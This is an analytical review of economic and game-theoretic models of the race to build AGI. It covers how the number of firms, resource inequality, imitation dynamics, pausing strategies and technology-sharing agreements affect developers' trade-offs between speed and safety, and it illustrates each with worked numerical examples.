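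### How the number of firms changes the effect of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, but vary the number of firms. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

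In their model, each firm can expect to gain when somebody builds AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each can expect to lose, but they all race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more extreme argument about when rivals deploy AGI, which is that making a catastrophe worse deters nobody because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision.

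Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also reduce the risk of catastrophe once AGI exists if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but it increases that risk if there are more.

A much simpler race than theirs, with invented numbers, shows one way such a reversal can arise. Each firm puts a share *a* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and if it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. Winning safely is worth *V*, a catastrophe costs every firm *D*, and the firms discount the future by 5% a year. In equilibrium, each firm chooses

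$$a = \frac{V-U}{2(V+D)}$$

where *U* is its expected payoff from the whole race. The better a firm's prospects, the less it gambles on speed. Extra resources bring AGI closer, so whatever the firm expects from AGI counts for more today. If it expects to gain, its prospects improve and it becomes more careful. If it expects to lose, they get worse and it becomes less careful.

In this race the critical number of firms is 2 + *V*/*D*, where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the damage from a catastrophe. If *V* is 2 and *D* is 1, the critical number is four. The table compares poorer and richer firms. If each worked alone and put everything into speed, a poorer firm would take 20 years on average to build AGI, and a richer firm, with ten times the resources, would take two.

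| Number of firms | Catastrophe risk with small resources | Catastrophe risk with ten times the resources | What a firm expects from AGI, with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 27% | a gain of 0.46 |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | nothing |
| 8 | 36% | 37% | a loss of 0.21 |

The changes are small compared with the tenfold increase in resources, though other numbers would make them larger or smaller. In this example, reducing the number of firms from eight to two improves safety more than any increase in resources does.

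The abstract of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper describes what happens when every firm has more resources, but it reports no result for firms with unequal resources. The simple race can cover that case. Suppose two firms share a fixed pool of resources. If they split it equally, each puts 73% of its share into safety and the risk of catastrophe is 27%. If one has nine times as much as the other, the rich firm puts 82% into safety and still wins 83% of the time, while the poor firm puts in 67%. The risk falls to 21%. If one firm has the whole pool and no rival, the risk is 14%. Inequality lowers the risk here because the rich firm has more to lose. But this example assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so the poor firm's lower share of spending on safety does harm only in the 17% of races it wins.

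UChicago Harris reports that, in the original model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the simple race with two equal firms, suppose one commits to spending 80% on safety instead of 73%. The other then raises its own share to 75%, because a slower and safer rival improves its prospects, and the risk falls from 27% to 23%. The firm that made the commitment wins only 44% of the time, but its expected payoff still rises by less than 1%, while its rival's rises by about a quarter. A firm therefore gains little by committing and would much rather its rival did so.

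### When two competitors are the worst number

A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The most reckless player alone determines the risk. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, and in equilibrium all the players are equally reckless.

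How reckless they are depends on the player that values winning the most. If that player values winning π times as much as it fears a catastrophe, and there are *N* players, its temptation to loosen restrictions a little further is proportional to

$$\frac{(N-1)\pi}{N(N+\pi)}$$

With only one player, this temptation is zero. For π below 1, it is largest with two players and shrinks as more join. At π = 0.1, it is more than twice as large with two players as with ten. When there are many players, a slightly more powerful system rarely changes who wins, and each player has a smaller chance of winning, so it mostly thinks about surviving. If winning matters much more than a catastrophe, the temptation is greatest with more than two players, such as three or four at π = 5.

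This is a strong objection to mergers that stop at two companies. If the players fear a catastrophe more than they want to win, merging three developers into two makes the race more dangerous. The later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Polborn also worked on, suggests the opposite. In the 2025 model, the only drawback of restrictions is lost power, and the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. In the later model, firms have limited resources, and giving more to safety leaves less for speed. So whether merging three frontier developers into two would help depends on which model is closer to reality.

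### Concentrating resources as a policy

Jensen and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both find that concentrating resources can reduce the risk, but they disagree about when giving developers more compute is safe. Jensen and colleagues find that it depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it depends on the number of firms. Suppose there are two equal developers, θ is 1.5, and safety and performance respond equally well to compute. Jensen and colleagues would then expect cheaper compute for both to raise the risk, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect it to lower the risk if two is below the critical number of firms. Nobody knows the value of θ or the critical number for real AI companies, so a government can't use either model to decide whether to tax compute or subsidise it.

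In UChicago Harris's account, Dziuda describes limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public AI project that put safety first could help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Such a project would add a competitor, so the number of developers may matter less than how many of them put winning ahead of safety.

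One objection to consolidation is that competition can make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build services on a language model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. Accidents cost them money, so a business with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A single merged company would have no rivals to take sales from and would probably spend less.

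Tsoy excludes catastrophes and studies harms such as toxic answers and bad legal advice, which customers can see and hold against a company. In Tsoy's model, the company that supplies the language model may also spend too little on safety because others get part of the benefit, and frontier developers are in that position. Competition among the companies that use the language model, such as travel agencies, may therefore make chatbots more polite without making the underlying model less likely to cause a catastrophe.

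Having only one developer is also risky. *The polarity problem draft*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if several superintelligent systems exist, humanity may survive even when some of them don't share human values, as long as enough of the others do. With only one system, survival depends on its developer having got it right. The same draft warns that several systems could fight each other for a long time, with people as the civilian casualties. In a model where every system can independently cause a disaster, having more of them can only add to the danger. The argument for several systems requires that those sharing human values can restrain those that don't, and none of these race models includes that possibility.

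A government would also have to choose the right company. The main results of Jensen and colleagues assume that whoever sets the prices knows how skilled each developer is and what it believes about safety. A real government would have to rely heavily on what the companies told it, and every company would have a reason to describe itself as the careful one. Jensen and colleagues leave for later work how much safety is lost when developers can hide their preferences. Choosing the wrong company would do serious harm, because the subsidy works by making it nearly impossible for anyone else to compete.

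Also, a government can merge only the companies within its reach. If the United States merged all its frontier developers into one and supported it generously, the new company would still face rivals in China. Support that didn't put the company far enough ahead to discourage those rivals could be the kind of moderate subsidy that Jensen and colleagues found can raise the risk. If only one rival were strong enough to compete, the merger would create a race between two developers, the most dangerous number in Polborn's model when both fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

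## Evolutionary race models with developers of unequal speed

The developers in the models so far work out their best response to their rivals. In evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to study animal behaviour, players need not calculate, because they try different strategies and copy the most successful ones. Some companies may behave more like this, since a firm that sees a rival succeed by skipping tests may do the same.

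*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to model a race in which precautions slow developers down. Two developers must complete *W* steps. In each round, a safe developer completes one step and pays a cost *c* for its precautions, while an unsafe developer completes *s* steps (*s* > 1) and pays nothing. Each round, the two also split a small benefit *b* from products they sell along the way, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish gets a prize *B*, which they split if they finish together. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it is unsafe in only half the rounds, the probability is half as large.

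The developers belong to a population, of 100 in most of the simulations, and race each other in pairs. Now and then one of them, A, compares its average payoff *f* with that of another, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where β sets how strongly success attracts imitators. Occasionally a developer switches strategy at random, so a behaviour that has died out can return.

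### Which behaviour pays and which one spreads

In what Han and colleagues call the early regime, the prize is close enough that *B*/*W* is much larger than *b*, so only the prize matters. Payoffs are averages per round. Two safe developers finish together after *W* rounds, so each gets *B*/2*W* per round. An unsafe developer finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, so the same prize is worth *s* times as much per round if there is no disaster.

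Suppose that *s* is 1.5, as in the game that people play in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. If *p*ᵣ is 0.6 and *B*/*W* is 100, a developer can expect the following per round:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 |

Developers get 50 each if all of them are safe and 30 each if none are. Safety is the better outcome for the group whenever

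$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

which is one third at *s* = 1.5. However, an unsafe developer does better than a safe one against either kind of rival, so imitators will copy it.

To find out which behaviour spreads in general, Han and colleagues use risk dominance. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if a single developer using it is more likely to convert a whole population than a single developer using the other strategy would be to convert it back. In a large population, this is the strategy that pays more on average against a rival that is equally likely to use either one. In the table, safety gets 50 + 0 and recklessness gets 60 + 30, so recklessness is risk-dominant. Safety is risk-dominant only if

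$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

The 3 is there because an unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, which adds up to three halves. A safe developer wins half a prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one.

At *s* = 1.5, this second threshold is 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range above it the compliance zone, where safe development is better for the group and also spreads. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the group and also spreads. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues say this is the only zone where the early race needs regulation to change how developers behave.

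Developers can end up cutting corners even when universal safety is a Nash equilibrium. At *p*ᵣ = 0.7, a safe developer gets 50 against a safe rival and an unsafe one gets 45, so nobody in a population of safe developers gains by cutting corners. But universal recklessness is also an equilibrium, because against an unsafe rival a safe developer gets nothing and an unsafe one gets 22.5. Imitation tends to lead to the reckless equilibrium because an unsafe developer's payoffs against the two kinds of rival add up to more than a safe developer's (67.5 versus 50).

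Having more developers in each race widens the dilemma zone. With *N* of them, safety spreads only if

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{sNH_N}, \qquad H_N = 1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}.$$

For five developers and *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, and one is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Retaliation doesn't help much either. Han and colleagues include developers that start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In the early race, this strategy leaves the threshold unchanged because the unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, and a developer that then matches its speed never catches up.

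### What the thresholds take for granted

Averaging payoffs per round gives speed a value of its own. This makes sense if the winner can start another race immediately, or if having AI sooner is worth something. If developers cared only about getting the prize, not when they got it, safety would be better for the group at any *p*ᵣ above zero, and it would spread when *p*ᵣ was above two thirds, whatever the value of *s*. This would remove the innovation zone and the argument for leaving unsafe developers alone when the risk is low.

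The model also assumes that a disaster destroys the prize. If an unsafe developer's system fails just before the finish, its safe rival gets nothing, although it could have carried on and won. If a surviving developer instead collected the whole prize when its rival failed, and failures were independent, there would be almost no dilemma zone at *s* = 1.5. Safety would be better for the group when the disaster risk was above about 0.58, and would spread when it was above about 0.59. The case for regulating this race therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster ruins the prize for everyone, even though Han and colleagues describe the risk as personal.

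In this model, an outcome is better for the group if it gives developers a higher average payoff. Accident harm to anyone else is not counted. This omission matters most in what Han and colleagues call the late regime, in which the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about the benefit *b* from each round. Whether safety spreads then depends mostly on the chance that an unsafe developer is discovered and loses that round's benefit. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and a 50% chance of discovery in each round, their formulas imply that safety spreads at any level of risk, although unsafe development gives the group a higher payoff when *p*ᵣ is below one third. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should encourage risk-taking in such cases, but a government that also counted harm to the public might decide against it.

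### Sanctions and rewards that change speed

A safe developer loses the early race because it is slower. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can change a rival's speed. Some punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it. Others reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for example by lending it staff or sharing knowledge. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows the developer that does it.

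If a safe developer punishes an unsafe rival, and this cuts the rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and its own from 1 to 0.75, the safe developer finishes a 100-step race after about 133 rounds, while the rival would need 198. When punishment slows the punisher only a little and the rival a lot, as it does here, safety can spread even when *p*ᵣ is low. Han and colleagues consider this a drawback in the innovation zone, where they want developers to take risks.

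Punishment can work even when it completely stops both the punisher and the punished developer. Neither can then win, but punishers still share prizes when they meet each other. In this case, punishers spread wherever *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*, which covers the entire dilemma zone.

Rewards are gentler, but developers don't keep giving them. If a reward adds 3 to a safe rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, rewarding developers can displace unsafe ones when *p*ᵣ is above 0.44, while ordinary safe developers need it to be above 0.78. But safe developers that accept rewards and give none do better still, so the population shifts from rewarding developers to merely safe ones, and then back to unsafe ones. Both schemes also require developers to see whether a rival skipped its precautions in the previous round, which real companies often can't.

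### Developers with unequal numbers of rivals

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* gives all developers the same choice of speeds but varies how many rivals they have. It simulates the same race on scale-free networks, where most developers compete with a few others and a small number, the hubs, compete with many. Each network has 1,000 developers with an average of four rivals. For comparison, it also simulates the race on a square grid of 1,024 developers with exactly four rivals each.

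On the grid, the results were almost the same as when every developer could meet every other. On the scale-free networks, unsafe behaviour became much less common in the dilemma zone of the early race, especially when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with each other. Some unsafe behaviour remained, but safety took hold at lower levels of risk. Having few rivals made little difference by itself, so the change came from inequality in the number of rivals.

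In the dilemma zone, hubs were more likely than other developers to end up safe. The payoffs in the earlier table suggest that this is because being copied raises a safe hub's payoff but lowers an unsafe hub's. Developers in these simulations copy whoever has the highest total payoff, and a hub's total comes from many races. An unsafe hub with 40 safe rivals gets 2,400, but only 1,200 once they have all copied it. A safe hub gets 2,000 once all 40 rivals have copied it. Even if only ten of the 40 are safe, it gets 500, while an unsafe developer with four rivals gets at most 240.

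When the simulations divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals, the benefit almost vanished. The benefit therefore depends on hubs looking successful because of their size rather than their results in each race. Real companies may well copy the biggest firm in an industry without adjusting for its size, but this is an untested assumption of the model.

The simulations then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, which had the most rivals. At *p*ᵣ = 0.5, in the dilemma zone, unsafe behaviour among the other developers fell sharply as hubs were made safe, then levelled off. At *p*ᵣ = 0.1, where risk-taking is favoured in the model, it fell much more gradually. In the late regime, fixing only the largest hub as safe, one developer in a thousand, usually made the whole population safe, even when risk-taking would have benefited the group more. In a population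 without hubs, fixing a tenth of the developers as safe had very little effect on the rest.

This makes a case for regulating only the most prominent companies, at least if smaller ones follow their example. In further simulations, also giving a small group of committed hubs either a large increase in funding or a bonus meant to represent faster development improved safety only slightly. But the bonus was added directly to the hubs' payoffs, which made them more attractive to copy. It didn't help them finish before an unsafe rival, so the simulations provide little evidence about a safe developer that really is faster.

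Frontier AI also probably lacks this kind of network. Each frontier developer competes with nearly all the others, so the field is more like the population in which everyone can meet everyone, which has no hubs.

### A large developer against a small one

No developer in these models is faster than another from the start. The two-developer race is easy to extend to unequal speeds. The version below is an illustration, not a published model.

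The large developer moves at speed *k* when it is safe and *ks* when it is unsafe, with *k* > 1. The small developer still moves at 1 or *s*. Only the prize counts, the faster developer always wins it, and payoffs are averages per round as before. Each developer chooses its best response. Imitation would make less sense here, because a small developer that copied a large one's strategy would not get the same results.

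For example, the small developer might need 36 months to finish safely and 24 months if it cuts corners, which makes *s* 1.5. A large developer with *k* = 2 would need 18 months or 12, and one with *k* = 1.2 would need 30 or 20. With *p*ᵣ at 0.6 and *B*/*W* at 100, the payoffs are:

| Large developer | Small developer | *k* = 2: large, small | *k* = 1.2: large, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 200, 0 | 120, 0 |
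| Safe | Unsafe | 200, 0 | 0, 60 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 120, 0 | 72, 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 120, 0 | 72, 0 |

If *k* is greater than *s*, the large developer wins whatever either developer does. It gets *kB*/*W* by being safe and (1 − *p*ᵣ)*ksB*/*W* by being unsafe, so it is safe exactly when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*. Safety becomes better for a group of equal developers at the same threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears. At *s* = 1.5, the large developer is safe at any risk above 0.33, while safety spreads among equal developers only above 0.78. Below 0.33, the large developer is unsafe even though it would win anyway, because being unsafe gets it the prize sooner. If it didn't care when it got the prize, it would always be safe.

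If *k* is between 1 and *s*, the large developer wins when both are safe or both are unsafe, but loses when only it is safe. In the example, it then takes 30 months, while its unsafe rival takes 24. A safety rule that binds only the large developer would therefore make it lose at *k* = 1.2 but not at *k* = 2. If the rule binds both, the large developer complies and wins in either case.

Without a rule, the large developer at *k* = 1.2 can't rely on the small one to stay safe, because the small one gets nothing if it stays safe and loses but 60 if it cuts corners. So the large developer cuts corners too and gets 72. The small developer is then certain to lose, and since only the prize is at stake, it has no reason to prefer safe or unsafe development. If it keeps cutting corners, the large developer has to do the same. If it returns to safety, the large developer does better by being safe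 too (120 instead of 72), which gives the small one an incentive to cut corners again.

The benefits and costs that the early race ignores can determine the small developer's choice. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the values Han and colleagues use in most of their simulations, it would get about 0.4 per round by losing safely and 0.7 by losing unsafely, so both developers would be unsafe. The small one would prefer to lose safely only if *p*ᵣ were above about 0.76.

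Even then, a slight preference for safety reduces the risk of disaster only a little. Suppose the small developer gets *v* per round if it is safe and loses, perhaps because customers trust it, and nothing if it is unsafe and loses. If *v* is below 60, both developers choose at random between safe and unsafe in equilibrium. The small one is unsafe 40% of the time, and the large one is safe with probability *v*/60. If *v* is 6, the large developer is safe only 10% of the time, and the risk that the winner causes a disaster falls from 60% to about 56%. If *v* is above 60, the small developer has no reason to be unsafe, and both are safe.

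How much a runner-up can keep therefore matters. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems influence each other, criticises existing race models for focusing on winner-takes-all contests. It points out that open and proprietary AI models already coexist and serve different customers. In such a market, *v* could be large enough to keep a small developer safe, especially if the chance of disaster is high. At *p*ᵣ = 0.9, *v* would need to be only 15.

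A slight advantage can also be worse for safety than none. At *p*ᵣ = 0.9, equal developers that are both safe share the prize, and neither gains by cheating. At *k* = 1.2, the small developer no longer gets half the prize, so it cheats for an expected payoff of 15, and the large one has to respond. The large developer becomes safe again only when *k* passes 1.5. Jensen and colleagues similarly find that a moderate subsidy can raise the risk, though for a different reason. If the race involved some luck, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, these changes would be gradual instead of sudden.

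### More developers, changing capacity and shared disasters

With more than two developers, the outcome for the large one depends on its speed relative to its fastest rival. At *k* = 2, it can be safe and still beat any number of small developers, but with a second developer of its own size, it is again in a race between equals. At *k* = 1.2, one unsafe small developer is enough to beat it.

The illustration also keeps *k* fixed for the whole race, but real developers can gain or lose capacity. If *k* starts at 2 and later falls below 1.5, a developer that could at first take precautions and stay ahead may have to drop them near the end, when they might matter most.

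Finally, in the models so far, a disaster harms only the developer responsible, except that it also destroys the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* defends this focus on the grounds that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. That is plausible for a faulty product but less so for a catastrophe. Han and colleagues tested a version in which the safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff in a disaster, and the thresholds in the early race stayed the same. But this was a weak test, because a safe developer that has lost an early race has almost no payoff left to lose.

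The outcome could change if a disaster reduced every developer's payoff by an amount *D*, on top of the lost prize. At *k* = 1.2 and *p*ᵣ = 0.6, the small developer would expect 60 − 0.6*D* from cheating against a safe rival, so it would stay safe if *D* were above 100, and both developers being safe would be an equilibrium. If only the winner's system could cause a disaster, though, both being unsafe would also be an equilibrium, because a large developer that alone became safe would lose the race to an unsafe rival and leave the risk unchanged. If the loser's system could also cause one, the small developer would have a reason to become safe even when it was sure to lose, and the large developer could then become safe too without losing the race.

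## Races over time, where leaders can pause and laggards can catch up

In most of the models so far, developers decide once how careful to be. Real developers can watch each other for years, slow down when the risk looks too high and speed up again when a rival gets close. Some older economic models of patent races allowed for this.

### When a laggard gives up

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a patent race stays competitive and when all but one firm drops out. They found that, under some conditions, even a tiny head start is enough to drive out every rival.

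Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patent is worth 200. Each month, a firm can complete one research step at a cost of 5 or two steps at a cost of 20. The leader has 10 steps left and the laggard has 13. If the laggard takes two steps in the first month while the leader takes one, the laggard has 11 left and the leader has 9. The leader then speeds up to two steps a month as well and finishes a month earlier. The laggard would have spent its money for nothing, so it gives up at the start. The leader can then take one step a month and pay 50 in total, instead of the 100 it would pay at two steps a month.

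The leader can slow down only because it would notice in time if a rival tried to catch up. If it were just one step ahead, it could lose the lead in one slow month.

A laggard has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog, that is, become the firm with the shortest expected time left until discovery. Suppose each month of slow research also gave the laggard a 10% chance of finding a shortcut that finished the work at once. That chance would be worth 20 and cost 5, so the laggard would keep going, and the leader would risk losing in every month it took its time. Christopher Harris and John Vickers also studied how laggards become discouraged, in models from 1985 and 1987 in which firms respond to each other's progress.

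### A race in which both firms share the danger

The leader in a patent race slows down only to save money, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model development costs nothing, and the reason to slow down is the risk of a disaster that would ruin both firms.

Each of two firms chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) either rises with the distance between the two or stays the same. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability *A*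 whose rival has capability *A′* earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A-\beta A'}$$

where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β how much its rival's progress hurts it.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is easier to picture with ten years as the unit of time. A firm at full speed then raises its own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10% a year. Firms discount the future at 30% a year, and safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. For simplicity, suppose the hazard is 9% a year everywhere above the threshold.

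Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, the laggard still does, but the leader develops to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or the laggard catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader moves along the threshold until the laggard draws level. From then on, both firms advance only as fast as safety does, and there is no risk.

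Whether the leader profits from letting the laggard catch up depends on whether the laggard then slows down too. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and one year ahead. If both firms race forever, the leader's future profits are worth about 3.45 years of its current profits. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the laggard draws level after two years. The leader's future profits are then worth 3.70 years of current profits if the laggard also slows down, but 3.40 if the laggard keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again.

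Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The first is the profit growth each firm gives up when both move at the speed of safety instead of racing, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 5% a year in the example. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The second is the profit growth a firm gives up when it slows down while its rival keeps racing, which is (1 − *g*)α, or 10% a year. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

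When the hazard rate is between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can get there by slowing down alone. A safety rule might work in this range mainly by convincing each firm that the other will slow down. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

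A bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait. The leader waits so that the laggard will also show restraint, but the laggard does so only after catching up, which takes longer when it is further behind. At a hazard of 9%, a leader on the threshold slows down if it is less than about 2.9 years ahead and races forever if it is further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under the pacing strategy, widening the gap never makes a leader pause if it would otherwise race. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, though, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead is.

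A pause also has to start early enough, because the danger continues until safety catches up. At a hazard of 9%, two tied firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety would catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise, they race forever.

Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do. Fudenberg and Koh also take the speed of safety research as given, so a rich firm can't pay to increase it, unlike developers in Jensen and colleagues' model.

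### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, creates no risk and stays hidden from the rival. A firm can therefore race in secret while its rival keeps to the speed of safety. By the time the rival notices, the secret racer has built a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay. Because the firms have the same top speed, the rival can't catch up if the secret racer keeps racing.

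Suppose each firm threatens to race forever if it sees the other break the pace. Applied to the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing is still an equilibrium:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any delay |

With these numbers, a delay of a few months matters only when the hazard is barely high enough for pacing at all.

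Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. In some of the one-shot models, developers that knew a rival was close became less careful, but they could use that information only to decide how many precautions to skip. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up.

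Firms in this model can restart after a pause, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops can never resume. When disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If the firms can't monitor each other perfectly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

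### What a faster leader would change

The two firms in the 2026 models differ in position but have the same top speed. One version of the September model lets them earn different profits, and the firms then pace permanently only if each prefers that to racing. Fudenberg and Koh give no result for a firm that can develop faster than its rival, and several of their proofs rely on equal speeds. Their equations can still be extended to that case, at least roughly.

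If the leader can develop 1.5 times as fast as the laggard, it gives up more growth by moving at the speed of safety. In the example, a leader whose rival races regardless would then slow down only if the hazard were above 20% a year, instead of 10%. Even if the hazard isn't constant, extra speed can make racing more attractive to the leader but never less, because a faster leader can still do everything a slower one could.

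Greater inequality could also mean a slower laggard and a leader whose speed hasn't changed. The leader would still slow down on its own at the same hazard as before, but it would gain less from mutual restraint because a slower laggard takes less of its profits. If the two start level on the threshold, the leader prefers mutual pacing to racing at a hazard above 5% when the laggard is equally fast, 7.5% when it is three quarters as fast, and 10% when it is half as fast. At 10% the leader would slow down anyway, so with a half-speed laggard there is no range of hazards in which it would slow down only under an agreement.

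A faster leader can recover more easily if the laggard cheats, but it also gains more by cheating itself. If the laggard raced in secret for six months, it would gain a lead equal to three months of its own full-speed work, and a leader 1.5 times as fast could close that gap in another six months. If the leader raced in secret for the same period, it would gain twice as large a lead, and the laggard could never catch up unless the leader slowed down.

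If a law forbids both firms to pass the safety threshold, a leader that is on the threshold and one year ahead can advance only as fast as safety research. A laggard that can develop twice as fast as that draws level in two years. One that is 20% faster than safety research needs ten years, and one that is slower never catches up. A floor that both developers obey preserves the lead in the one-shot models, but a limit tied to the progress of safety research can reduce or eliminate it. The leader's extra capacity helps only if it can speed up safety research, because the law stops the leader from using it to pull ahead. A laggard that ignores the law will eventually overtake the leader if it develops faster than safety research.

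### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader may be able to offer a laggard knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that do AI research. In each period, a state that does research may make a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Discoveries are useful in themselves, and any new one may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

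Under the agreement that Stafford and Trager model, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative discovery for itself. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to acting without one, which in many cases means racing. While the agreement holds, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, since only the leader tests anything new. Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, but they expect that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to skimp on it.

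When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning either accepts the agreement or gives up even without one. When those discoveries are worth more, the laggard may want to do research no matter how far behind it is, and the agreement may then work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

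In the main example, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. The winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. Both developers accept the agreement only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because the laggard is too weak a threat to be worth paying.

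Lower stakes can make agreement harder. When the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts an agreement at every gap, but the leader never does, because it no longer fears a race enough. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the two won't agree at any gap.

Paying the laggard can fail where sharing technology succeeds, though in other cases only money works. A paid laggard falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, until the leader can stop paying without fearing a race. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before the gap gets that large. The leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the agreement collapses. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a race.

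Stafford and Trager also tested versions in which one state can't see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret but risks an accident that would expose the research. The agreement still holds in some cases, such as when accidents are very damaging or transformative AI is far off.

Their historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first concentrated on banning the spread of weapons, then added the promises about civilian technology after other states objected. Several of those states were close enough to building a bomb to be a threat, but not so close that they refused to give it up.

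This fits the Goldilocks effect but doesn't test it. Alliances and security guarantees also kept states from building weapons. Stafford and Trager cite one historian who rejects the view that the treaty traded technology for restraint, and evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. AI developers might have the same problem, since knowledge that helps a laggard build ordinary products may also help it build the system it promised not to build.

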